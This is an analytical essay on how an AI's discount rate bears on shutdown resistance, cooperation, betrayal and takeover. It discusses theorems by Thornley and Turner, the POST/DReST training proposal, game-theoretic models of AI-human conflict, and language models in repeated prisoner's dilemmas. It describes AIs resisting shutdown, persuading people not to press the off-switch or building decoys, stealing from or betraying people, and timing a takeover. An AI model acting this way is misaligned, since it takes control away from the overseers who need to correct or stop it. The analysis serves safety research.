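In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person knows from experience that stealing is wrong and walks away, and the number of other things they could do with the snake hardly affects this. Under the assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be just as likely to steal the albino one as to leave it. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so their training constrains what they do in new ones.

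He makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues' method of reassigning rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would prefer to rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but this doesn't mean that the person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reassignments that favour crime, without making crime any more likely.

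He also challenges what the theorem for every γ shows about shutdown by applying it to another case. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything that the two rooms offer, so most reward functions favour going there, at any discount factor. If AI systems would behave this way, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being off, then counting states is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

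Thorstad also argues that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which could include helping people or saving whales. A result about avoiding shutdown therefore does not show that an agent would try to disempower humanity. This objection is fair, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether an impatient agent would defend itself.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the objection about reassigning rewards. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) also distinguishes between an AI that knows what people want and one that acts on it. Thorstad supports his case partly with the good moral understanding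 of language models, but a model could understand why people disapprove of a plan and still carry it out.

But in May 2023 Turner conceded much of the practical point in a note he added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the theorems. He called the post technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gave a very unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training.

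The percentages in this section all come from treating rewards as random or every reassignment as equally likely, so they should not be read as forecasts. But the mechanism they illustrate does not require random goals. If an agent's goal makes some distant state much better than being off, a higher γ gives that state more weight in the agent's decision.

### Why a patient agent will pay

Thornley's argument does not depend on how likely each goal is. He represents each of an agent's possible lives as a list of numbers that measure how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. A life ends when someone presses the agent's shutdown button. Thornley then assumes the following about the agent's preferences.

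- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Option set independence: its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Pareto indifference: it is indifferent between two lives that have the same numbers at every step and end at the same time.
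- Patience: in at least some cases, it will accept a loss now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse a gain now that brings a large enough loss later.

None of these conditions requires exponential discounting, so an agent with hyperbolic discounting can satisfy them too.

A numerical example shows how the short proof works. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. If nobody interferes, it will discover 50 facts today and 60 tomorrow, written (50, 60). If somebody presses the shutdown button tonight, the result will be (50, shutdown). Suppose also that the agent is patient enough to prefer (40, 80) to (50, 60), and (50, 60) to (60, 40).

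By completeness, the agent prefers (50, 60) to (50, shutdown), prefers (50, shutdown) to (50, 60), or is indifferent between them. If it prefers (50, 60), by transitivity it also prefers (40, 80) to (50, shutdown), so it would give up 10 facts today to prevent the shutdown and discover 80 tomorrow. If it prefers (50, shutdown), by transitivity it also prefers (50, shutdown) to (60, 40), so it would give up 10 facts today to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, it would do either.

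The theorem therefore shows only that patient agents will sometimes give something up to influence the shutdown button in one direction or the other, not that they resist shutdown. An agent that makes a sacrifice to be switched off is a different kind of problem from one that does so to stay on. The agent that gives up 10 facts to survive also does better tomorrow, with 80 facts instead of 60, so the proof does not establish that it would give up 10 facts for survival alone.

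Thornley suggests that a reasonably useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. If such an agent considers being shut down exactly as good as running and discovering nothing, it will give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. An agent with exponential discounting makes this trade only if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. It would give up as many as 101γ facts now to avoid the shutdown, which is about 10 at γ = 0.1, about 100 at γ = 0.99, and zero only at γ = 0.

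However, an agent with γ = 0 would be of little use. Thornley points out that each action starts a new step, so an agent that acts more often has shorter steps. An agent that cared only about the next step would look to people like it was "flailing wildly". Even agents that seem quite impatient to people need a γ very close to 1 if they act often. For example, an agent that acts once a second needs a γ of about 0.9998 to give half weight to the result of an hour's work.

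He still considers impatience a promising approach. Developers could give an agent more reward for discovering a fact early than for discovering it late. This training might not make the agent impatient, however. Also, a more useful agent has to be more patient, and a more patient agent will give up more to influence its button. Impatience would therefore work only if people could ensure that interfering with the button always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

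Training the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would give it more reason not to interfere, but Thornley doubts this is enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, such as blocking a person's way, but not others, like persuading someone not to press the button or building a decoy. Patience makes this problem worse because a patient agent will spend more effort looking for a method its training did not cover. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

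Thorstad's objection that an agent may care about being asked to shut down is aimed at another of Thornley's theorems, but it also affects this one. Pareto indifference rules out an agent that cares whether it obeyed a request, unless the numbers for each step already include obedience. If they do, disobeying lowers the value of a longer life, and a patient agent may be unwilling to give up anything to extend it. The theorem would still hold for such an agent, but what it implies in practice would depend on how much the agent valued obedience.

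### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. Another of his theorems shows how rarely an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, and its preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two lives, so it has a reason to care whether the button is pressed.

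An agent without complete preferences can lack a preference in all 36. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option need not create a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one offers an extra pound a week. Someone with a preferential gap between two careers, perhaps music and law, will still have no preference after the same raise. The proposed agent has a preferential gap between any two lives of different lengths. It has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 5, or even 500.

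The idea is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one complete course of events. It blocks Thornley's proof at the first step, because the agent prefers neither carrying on nor shutdown, and is not exactly indifferent between them.

This separates impatience from self-defence. When comparing lives of the same length, the agent can discount at any rate its designers choose, and the rate gives it no reason to live longer. It could prefer discovering 5 facts today and none tomorrow to the reverse, and so want its work done soon, or it could be patient enough to carry out a long project.

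Most real actions only change the chances of a long or a short life, so a rule about complete lives does not by itself settle what the agent does. The training experiments aim for an agent that considers each possible length separately and does as well as it can for that length. Suppose that paying 1 coin would raise its chance of a long life from 10% to 90%. Whether its life turns out to be short or long, paying leaves it 1 coin poorer than it could have been in a life of that length. The agent therefore does not pay, even if it is perfectly patient. By comparison, the agent with γ = 0.999 in the off-switch model would give up about 900 steps of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown.

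Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train such agents, building on work that Thornley and others published in 2025. The agents move around a gridworld, a small grid of squares with walls and coins. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps unless the agent extends it by moving onto a button. In one example, pressing the button extends the episode from two steps to five.

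The training uses a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent earns more for collecting more of the coins available in an episode of the length it chose, but less if it has often chosen that length before. The discount applies to repetition, not time. Always choosing long episodes would shrink the agent's reward, so it learns to vary the length at random while still collecting coins efficiently.

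Cullen and colleagues score the trained agents on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible episode lengths. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the long episode 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could collect in an episode of the same length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. This shows that the reward can produce the intended behaviour in a very simple environment, with few possible lengths and a best route for each that is easy to calculate. The result is much weaker evidence about systems that can affect their own survival in ways that nobody listed in advance.

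Thorstad's main criticism is that the measure of usefulness doesn't capture a loss of performance. Suppose the best short episode yields 1 coin and the best long one yields 2. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 2 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, yet both score perfectly on usefulness because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the long episode offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores the effect of paying on whether he goes to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will run.

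Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax" and thinks that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown. He thinks the existing arguments have not shown such resistance to be very likely.

Having no preference about how long it runs would make an agent less useful, by an amount that depends on its job. The loss might be small for an AI that answers questions on a server that people maintain, since it could do little of use to keep itself running. The loss would be larger for a cleaning robot that had to interrupt its work to recharge, because it would have no reason to accept the interruption for the sake of a longer working day. A more serious difficulty is that the agent would have no preference between a short life that harmed nobody and a long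 one that ended in disaster. It would not choose an early shutdown to prevent the disaster, so its designers would have to rely on other people to switch it off.

The protection is also limited, since a neutral agent does not refuse to prolong its life. In the gridworld it presses the button about half the time, because it has no preference either way. If such an agent could disable its off-switch without giving anything up, it might do so by chance. Any loss, however small, would deter it, whereas an impatient agent stops resisting only when it would lose more than resistance is worth at its discount rate.

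## An impatient AI choosing between cooperation and conflict

In the off-switch model, an agent that disables its off-switch gives something up now to protect later rewards, so impatience can only favour leaving people in control. Other kinds of conflict have the opposite timing. An AI that steals money or sabotages a competitor may gain at once, but it loses the benefit of people's future cooperation, which matters little to an impatient AI.

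Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks people depends on how the utility it expects from cooperating compares with what it expects from winning a fight and from losing one. An AI that might defeat people but cannot be confident of it has less reason to try, so he finds Omohundro's drives less threatening in such an AI than in an all-powerful one.

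Suppose an AI that discounts future rewards earns 1 per step forever if it cooperates. If it fights, it earns 10 per step forever if it wins and nothing if it loses. When the fight is over instantly, the AI should fight if its chance of winning is above 10%, whatever its discount factor, because impatience reduces the value of victory and the value of peace in the same proportion.

The discount factor matters once the two options bring rewards at different times. The table adds a fight that lasts ten steps, during which the AI gets no reward. The last column covers a theft, after which people never deal with the AI again and it gets no further reward.

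| γ | Chance of winning needed, instant fight | Chance of winning needed, ten-step fight | Smallest theft worth losing all cooperation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 11% | 100 steps of reward |
| 0.9 | 10% | 29% | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 10% | does not fight | 2 steps |

The agent with γ = 0.5 would not start the ten-step fight even if certain to win, but it would betray people for anything worth more than two steps of reward. The most patient agent is much more willing to fight a long war and much less willing to steal.

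Impatience also affects when an AI attacks. Suppose its chance of winning would rise from 20% now to 60% in ten steps. Leaving aside what it earns in the meantime, it waits if γ is above about 0.9 and otherwise attacks immediately. An impatient AI is therefore more likely to attack too early and fail, which would at least warn people about later systems. Still, Sotala (2018) thinks a premature attack could kill hundreds of millions of people without giving the AI control of the world. An early attack is also not good evidence of impatience. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* points out that an AI with rivals may attack despite a low chance of winning, because a rival could move first and reduce that chance further.

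### Repeated dealings

The standard model of cooperation over time is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, a player can respond to defection by defecting in later rounds, and the harshest response is to defect in every round after that.

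Against a player who retaliates in this way, constant cooperation is worth 3/(1−γ). Defecting is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

γ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so even permanent retaliation does not deter the agent from defecting.

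This threshold assumes that retaliation comes one step after the betrayal. If people take n steps to discover the betrayal and respond, the AI collects 5 in each step, and the condition becomes γ^n ≥ 0.5. So with these payoffs, the AI cooperates only if its half-life of utility is at least as long as the delay before retaliation. An AI with a half-life of a week would betray people who checked its work once a month, but not people who checked it daily and responded at once.

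A more forgiving response requires more patience. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A defector can win back its cooperation by accepting a single bad round, so tit-for-tat deters only agents with γ of at least 2/3. Some bargains require less patience than constant cooperation does. For example, two players could take turns defecting while the other cooperates. The cooperating player gets 0 instead of the 1 it could get by defecting, then gets 5 in the next round. If any breach ends the arrangement permanently, it holds for γ as low as 0.25. The players average 2.5 per round instead of 3, but a very impatient AI can keep this bargain because each concession is small and the gain comes quickly.

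Some writers have concluded that far-sightedness would make an AI behave better. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes Hall's proposal to look for traits that would make an AI treat people well and would also survive competition between AIs. His list includes long planning horizons. It also includes self-interest, because a community can't easily reward or punish an agent that has none.

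Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the case for tit-for-tat assumes players of equal power. They also think an agent would do better by appearing cooperative and cheating whenever it could get away with it. As an AI comes to depend less on people, it loses less when cooperation breaks down, so the threshold for γ rises. If the AI gets 2 instead of 1 from mutual defection, it needs γ of at least 0.67 to keep cooperating, and if it gets 2.5, it needs at least 0.8. Once mutual defection is as good for the AI as mutual cooperation, no amount of patience is enough. Patience therefore supports cooperation only while the AI still needs people, and rapid self-improvement could shorten that period.

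### Promises, threats and payments

Suppose an AI could gain 10 now by misbehaving, and people promise to pay it in two years if it doesn't. At γ = 0.99 per month, a payment of about 13 is enough. At γ = 0.9 it has to be about 125, and at γ = 0.5 about 168 million. The same arithmetic applies to threats, so a threat of punishment in two years would hardly affect an impatient AI. Paying or punishing the AI promptly avoids this problem.

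Paying an impatient AI immediately also looks cheap, because it places little value on the later rewards it is giving up. A claim to 1 per month for ever, starting in two years, is worth about 79 today to the agent with γ = 0.99 and only 0.8 to the one with γ = 0.9. People could apparently buy the second agent's claim for less than a month's reward. But two years later the AI will have spent the payment, and the reward it agreed to give up will be available at once. It will then gain by breaking its promise unless something prevents it. Exponential discounting keeps the AI's plans consistent over time, but that doesn't help, because its best plan from the start was to take the payment and break the promise. One solution would be for the AI to alter its own goals to win people's trust, as Bostrom suggests an agent might. Otherwise people would do better to pay for good behaviour month by month.

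Impatience weakens an AI's own threats. Carrying out a threat usually means accepting a loss now so that others take the next threat more seriously. An AI that cares little about the future has little reason to do this, so people who know it is impatient have less reason to give in.

Shulman proposes reducing the motive for conflict by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, provided that this doesn't make the AI less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious unwanted goals.

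Threatening to withdraw these benefits does little to deter an impatient AI, just as the loss of future dealings does little to deter it from theft. Satisfying the AI's preferences can still work, because the AI then has less to gain from betrayal. If the payoff for defecting alone falls from 5 to 3.5, the threshold for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This requires that people can satisfy the AI's preferences and that the benefits arrive without much delay.

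Trade might also be easier with an impatient AI because it would keep needing an income. An agent that adds up discounted rewards saves only if the return on its savings is higher than its discount rate. Suppose a patient AI earns 100 a year, saves half and receives a 5% return. After 30 years it has about 3,300, and the interest is larger than its wages, so people can no longer control it by threatening to stop paying. An AI with a discount rate of 10% would spend its earnings instead. But an AI that could triple its resources within a year by improving itself would save at any discount rate below 200%.

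An AI can discount its own rewards at a different rate from human welfare. People who want to bargain with a machine that cares about them may have reason to make its discount rate for human welfare match their own. Suppose people discount their own welfare at 5% a year and the machine discounts it at 20%. A harm of 100 in thirty years counts as about 23 to people and 0.4 to the machine, so the machine could threaten that harm while putting almost nothing it values at risk. If the machine instead discounts human welfare at only 0.1% a year, it can threaten delay. Postponing a benefit of 100 by ten years reduces its value by 39 for people but only 1 for the machine.

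A machine that wanted for people exactly what they wanted for themselves would use their discount rate when acting for them, but could discount its own rewards at any rate. A more basic objection to relying on trade is that a powerful enough machine could take what it wanted without bargaining, whatever its discount rate.

### When people strike first

People will also react to what they expect an AI to do. Saklakov adds their choice to his off-switch model by treating it as a game with the following outcomes.

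| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Both do well | The AI takes over and people do very badly |
| People shut it down first | The AI gets 0 and people do moderately well | Both do badly |

He claims that if the AI loses nothing by fighting people who trust it, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. People who foresee the danger try to shut the AI down, it fights back, and open conflict follows. If the AI would lose by fighting people who trust it, peace is possible. Very impatient agents would lose by fighting in his model, so impatience appears to protect both people and the AI from each other.

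Part of the claim is correct. If fighting is strictly better for a trusted AI, trust and cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because the AI would switch to fighting. If fighting and cooperating are equally good for the AI, however, trust and cooperation is an equilibrium by the ordinary definition, because the AI gains nothing by switching and people do better by trusting an AI that cooperates. This equilibrium is fragile, since any small change in the AI's favour would end it.

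Open conflict also doesn't follow as easily as Saklakov suggests. An AI that lets people shut it down gets 0, so an AI that expects a shutdown fights back only if its payoff from fighting is at least 0. Saklakov describes open conflict as very damaging to both sides, so that payoff may be below 0. In that case the AI won't fight, and people would rather trust it. But if they trust it, it would rather fight, and then they would rather shut it down, which makes it stop fighting and starts the cycle again.

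The only equilibrium in that case has both sides choosing at random. If the AI gains G by fighting people who trust it and loses L by fighting people who strike first, people trust it with probability L/(L+G). Suppose L is 20 steps of reward. In Saklakov's examples, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains 47.8 steps by resisting, so people would trust it about 30% of the time. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains only 0.74 steps, so people would trust it about 96% of the time. Peace is possible but unreliable in this version, and people can trust an AI more often when it has less to gain by fighting.

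A bigger problem is that the game holds the AI's gain from fighting fixed, whatever people do. Saklakov notes that the gain could rise if the AI expected an attack. By the same logic, it should fall if people trust the AI. If trust means that people never shut the AI down, then p = 0 and his formula gives a gain of −C − r. This is negative at every discount factor, because the AI would lose C and a step's reward without making its future any safer. In his model, the AI's only motive for fighting is the risk of shutdown, so real and credible trust would remove that motive even for a perfectly far-sighted AI.

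Outside the model, victory might bring more than safety. Suppose it raised a trusted AI's reward from r to w per step. Even with C = 0, the AI would fight only if γ were above r/w, because it would earn nothing during the step spent fighting. That threshold is 0.5 if victory doubles the reward and about 0.91 if it adds only 10%. Shulman's commitment to narrow the gap between r and w would therefore restrain all but the more patient agents. However, trusting the AI completely would mean giving up the off-switch, and people who are unsure of the AI's goals may find that hard to accept.

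Uncertainty about an AI's incentives could undo much of the benefit of impatience. The game assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but Saklakov also argues that calculating an advanced AI's incentives may be too difficult in practice. People who cannot tell an impatient AI from a patient one may shut down both. If the impatient AI expects this and has some chance of surviving a fight, it may fight back, even though it would have preferred to cooperate with people who trusted it.

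### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to the prospect of future dealings. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Every player played every other player in each of five phases, and the highest-scoring strategies gained copies in the next phase.

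After each round, the match ended with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. The researchers told the models this probability and asked them to maximise their total score. For a player with that aim, the three probabilities have the same effect as discount factors (γ) of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Permanent retaliation can sustain constant cooperation only at the first two.

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions with written explanations. They report that the models performed differently as the chance of a match ending changed, and that the models often mentioned this chance in their reasoning. But models given the same instructions behaved very differently. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and in one tournament they died out.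 Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was even more forgiving but outscored OpenAI's model in their direct matches. The prospect of future rounds evidently did not determine how cooperative a model was. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers ran each combination of conditions only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

A model can be more short-sighted than its situation warrants. Facing a 25% chance that the game would end before the next round, a Gemini model defected, explaining that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". Its opponent was playing a generous form of tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in ten. Cooperating would have earned Gemini at most 2 fewer points in that round and about 2.03 more on average in the next (0.75 × 0.9 × 3). Gemini did not know its opponent's strategy, so defecting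 was an understandable mistake, but the 25% chance of ending did not by itself justify it.

These games vary the risk that play will end, so they do not measure pure time preference. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament with the same payoffs in which some games last exactly 50 rounds and others have a 5% chance of ending after each round. The second kind lasts only 20 rounds on average, but in theory it supports cooperation much better. If both players know that round 50 is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Defecting in round 49 then brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This holds at every discount factor, so even a patient AI may have no selfish reason to cooperate if it knows exactly when people will retire it.

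## An AI with a one-second half-life of utility, and what an intelligence explosion does to it

A moderately impatient AI may still find a theft or a quick attack worthwhile, so a designer might try making it far more impatient. *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, a February 2019 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, suggested giving an AI a half-life of utility much shorter than a person's, perhaps as short as one second. This AI might know how to take over the world and still not try, because the benefits would come too late to matter to it. The author's later replies appear in *All of EulersApprentice's Comments + Replies*.

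The post's example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. With a ten-minute phone call, it could start a scheme that produces octillions of paperclips (an octillion is 10^27), but only after about half a year. If the AI is impatient enough, it values those paperclips less than the few it could make during the call, so it skips the call and keeps making paperclips as usual.

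The author meant this for prototypes. Developers would test an AI with a very short half-life, then lengthen it gradually as they became more confident that the AI would not kill them. The finished AI would discount the future about as much as people do.

### The hundred half-lives

The post estimates how short the half-life must be by counting the paperclips an AI could gain from taking over the world. The Earth contains about 6 × 10^27 grams of matter, enough for roughly that many one-gram paperclips. The post adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed, which brings the prize to about 10^30 paperclips, or close to 2^100. The prize loses half its value with each half-life of delay, so if it is 100 half-lives away, it is worth about one paperclip now. An AI with a one-second half-life would therefore give up a paperclip to start a takeover only if it could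 finish within about 100 seconds.

More generally, if the prize is B, the sacrifice now is C and the half-life is h, the longest delay the AI will accept is

T = h × log₂(B/C).

A prize a billion times larger would extend the longest acceptable delay by only 30 half-lives, so even a very crude estimate of the prize's size is useful. The half-life matters much more, because the longest acceptable delay is proportional to it. If the fastest takeover requires half a year, any half-life below about 1.8 days is short enough to deter the AI from starting. The AI with a one-second half-life would not start until it could complete the takeover about 158,000 times faster.

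The protection disappears as developers lengthen the half-life. Someone who discounts at 5% a year has a half-life of about 14 years, and an AI with the same half-life would accept a delay of 1,400 years for this prize. The danger begins when the half-life reaches a hundredth of the time a takeover takes, and developers are unlikely to know that time. They also could not infer much from good behaviour in the earlier tests, since an AI with a one-second half-life has no reason to attempt a slow takeover even if its goal is disastrous.

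### Bricks, free plans and time machines

One commenter replied that such an AI might throw a brick at somebody because it wanted to throw a brick, without caring that the brick would hit them two seconds later. Impatience reduces the weight of delayed harm as well as delayed gain. EulersApprentice was willing to accept this, since a thrown brick does less damage than a takeover and shows the developers what is wrong with the AI's goal. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answered: "It could throw a paperclip maximizer at you." An impatient AI might build a second, more patient AI because it was useful in the next few seconds, and the estimate puts no limit on what the second one would do. (Some commenters also expected the AI to remove its own discounting, which depends on how an agent would treat its discount function if it could rewrite it.)

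The estimate also assumes that the AI must give up something to start. As with the off-switch, an AI would start even a very long plan if this required no sacrifice. With a one-second half-life, a prize half a year away has a weight of about 2^−15,800,000, which is still more than zero. A real computer might round this weight to zero, as the usual 64-bit format for numbers does once the delay exceeds about 18 minutes. The AI would then be indifferent to the plan, and whether it started might be arbitrary.

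Even a very impatient AI might pursue a tiny chance of an enormous reward. One commenter imagined an AI that would do so if it saw a 0.0001% chance of using a galaxy's resources to send 10^30 paperclips back in time. The online post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* explains why discounting makes time travel so attractive. Suppose the weight an AI gives to rewards falls by 10% a year from the day it is switched on. After 70 years, a reward counts for only about 0.1% of what it would have counted for on the first day. If the AI thinks it has a 0.1% chance of getting back to that day, looking for a way back becomes its best option. An AI with a one-second half-life would reach this point after ten seconds.

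Readers of that post objected that 0.1% is far too high, and that the relevant figure is the chance that searching would help, not the chance that time travel is possible. But the weights fall so quickly that a lower chance only delays the search. Even if the chance were 10^−100, the AI with a one-second half-life would start searching after about five and a half minutes. The post proposes repeatedly resetting the weight of past moments to something small, so that the AI gains little by reaching them. Since the AI could still build other agents to travel back on its behalf, the post also suggests a cap on how much utility is possible at any one time.

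A cap would also help with less exotic prizes. If the AI's utility reaches its maximum at 10 paperclips, a takeover can never be worth more than 10 paperclips, and the AI will give up one paperclip now for a takeover only if the takeover takes less than 3.3 half-lives. The commenter who suggested this cap wanted to combine it with a short half-life and a penalty for large effects on the world. Each of these safeguards rests on doubtful assumptions, but the combination could work even if only one safeguard held.

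### Growth against impatience

The limit of 100 half-lives applies to an AI that makes its sacrifice at the start and gets the whole prize at the end. The same commenter pointed out that a series of short-term plans could also be dangerous if each one left the AI more powerful. If power produces paperclips and more power at the same time, both grow exponentially and the AI never has to give up one for the other. Suppose an AI's ordinary work doubles its resources every ten half-lives as a side effect. It would take over the world without ever finding a takeover plan worthwhile, because its resources would grow by a factor of 10^30 in about 1,000 half-lives, which is 17 minutes at a half-life of one second.

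*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives an economic model of how such a series might work. The AI in the model wants only paperclips, but it can take resources from anyone less powerful, so it invests in becoming the most powerful agent. It has to take from weak people first to gain the power to take from strong ones. If each theft brought in at least as many resources as it used within a half-life, an impatient AI could follow the same path, because it would only have to wait from one theft to the next.

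Power often does require a sacrifice, since resources that an AI spends on new machines are not available for paperclips. The AI then invests only if the return is higher than its discount rate, as with savings. In terms of half-lives, if invested resources double every D days and the AI's half-life is h days, then one unit that it leaves to grow for t days has a present value of

2^(t/D − t/h).

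This rises with t if D is less than h, and falls if D is greater. So the AI invests if its resources double faster than its utility halves. With a half-life of ten days, an investment that doubles every five days is worth twice the original amount after ten days, even after discounting. One that doubles every twenty days is worth only 71% of the original amount. The estimate of 100 half-lives follows from the same rule, because resources that double once per half-life take 100 half-lives to grow by a factor of 2^100.

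Economists use similar rules to decide how long to wait. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, describes Hotelling's rule for an exhaustible resource such as a mine. The owner leaves ore in the ground only if the profit per tonne is rising at least as fast as the owner's discount rate. With machines and other capital, whose returns fall as the stock grows, an owner does best to keep adding until the return from adding more falls to the discount rate plus the rate at which the capital wears out. Wear therefore has the same effect as impatience, and if people could reliably confiscate a fifth of an AI's resources every year, it would invest roughly as though its discount rate were 20 percentage points higher.

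Better technology has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI with k machines produces 20√k paperclips a year, each machine is worth one paperclip, and nothing wears out. The AI accumulates 10,000 machines if its discount rate is 10% a year, but only 100 if the rate is 100%. If a new design makes every stock of machines ten times as productive, the impatient AI also accumulates 10,000, because the improvement exactly offsets its tenfold higher discount rate.

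An AI may also look more impatient than it is because it has few resources. *Why wait?* explains that an agent with barely enough to survive can save almost nothing, so standard methods would estimate that it has a very high discount rate. An AI with just enough computing power to keep running might use everything at once during tests, then start investing once it had more.

### What faster growth changes

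An intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI systems, could bring distant rewards close enough to interest an impatient AI. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one day and would gain 10^30 paperclips from a takeover. If the takeover requires half a year, the prize is about 183 half-lives away and worth about 10^−25 paperclips now. If the AI becomes ten times faster at everything, the takeover requires 18 days and the prize is worth about 3 × 10^24 paperclips now. The AI's goal and discount rate are the same in both cases. A speed-up of about 1.8 times would be enough to change its mind, because the takeover would then take about 100 days and the prize would be worth about one paperclip now.

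This makes the safety margin fragile at any half-life close to a hundredth of the takeover time. A half-life of one second leaves a much larger margin, but an AI that impatient can't do much useful work.

Accelerating growth can also justify an investment that looks bad at first. Suppose an AI's first doubling of resources takes eight days, the next four, the next two, and so on, so that all the doublings together take less than 16 days. If growth stopped after the first doubling, an AI with a half-life of one day would lose heavily by investing, because one unit of resources would become two units that are together worth 1/128 of a unit today. But if growth continued for 100 doublings, the same investment would be worth about 10^25 units today. The decision depends on the average doubling time over the whole run, not the doubling time at the start, so an AI that could foresee the later doublings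 would invest even though the first ones were far too slow to be worthwhile on their own. Growth would eventually reach physical limits, but the AI would break even if it completed 16 doublings first.

Reinvested earnings might supply some of this growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* considers a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. If each chip cost $30,000 and the owner spent all the profit on more of them, the number of chips would double in about seven weeks at $20 an hour and four days at $200. Of these two cases, an AI with a half-life of a month would invest only at $200 an hour. These times exclude manufacturing, and earnings would fall as more chips competed for the same work.

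Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid progress will force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them. If an AI discounts by calendar time, faster progress also brings later rewards closer to the present, so the AI discounts them less. People would then have less time to respond to the AI just as it gained more reason to act.

### Calendar time and computation time

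A half-life of one day is measured in calendar time, but programs that learn from rewards usually discount by the step, so how long their half-life lasts depends on how fast they run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps, which takes 69 seconds at one step a second and about 7 seconds at ten. If nobody adjusts γ, faster hardware makes the program more impatient in calendar time.

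Whether this offsets the effects of faster thinking depends on what slows a plan down. The table gives the delay in half-lives for three takeover plans, before and after the AI's thinking becomes ten times faster. The AI initially has a half-life of one day, and it starts any plan that takes fewer than 100 half-lives. Building takes the same time after the speedup because it depends on factories and transport.

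| Plan | Before the speed-up | After, discounting by calendar time | After, discounting by computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 days of thinking | 183 | 18 | 183 |
| 60 days of thinking, then 30 of building | 90 | 36 | 360 |
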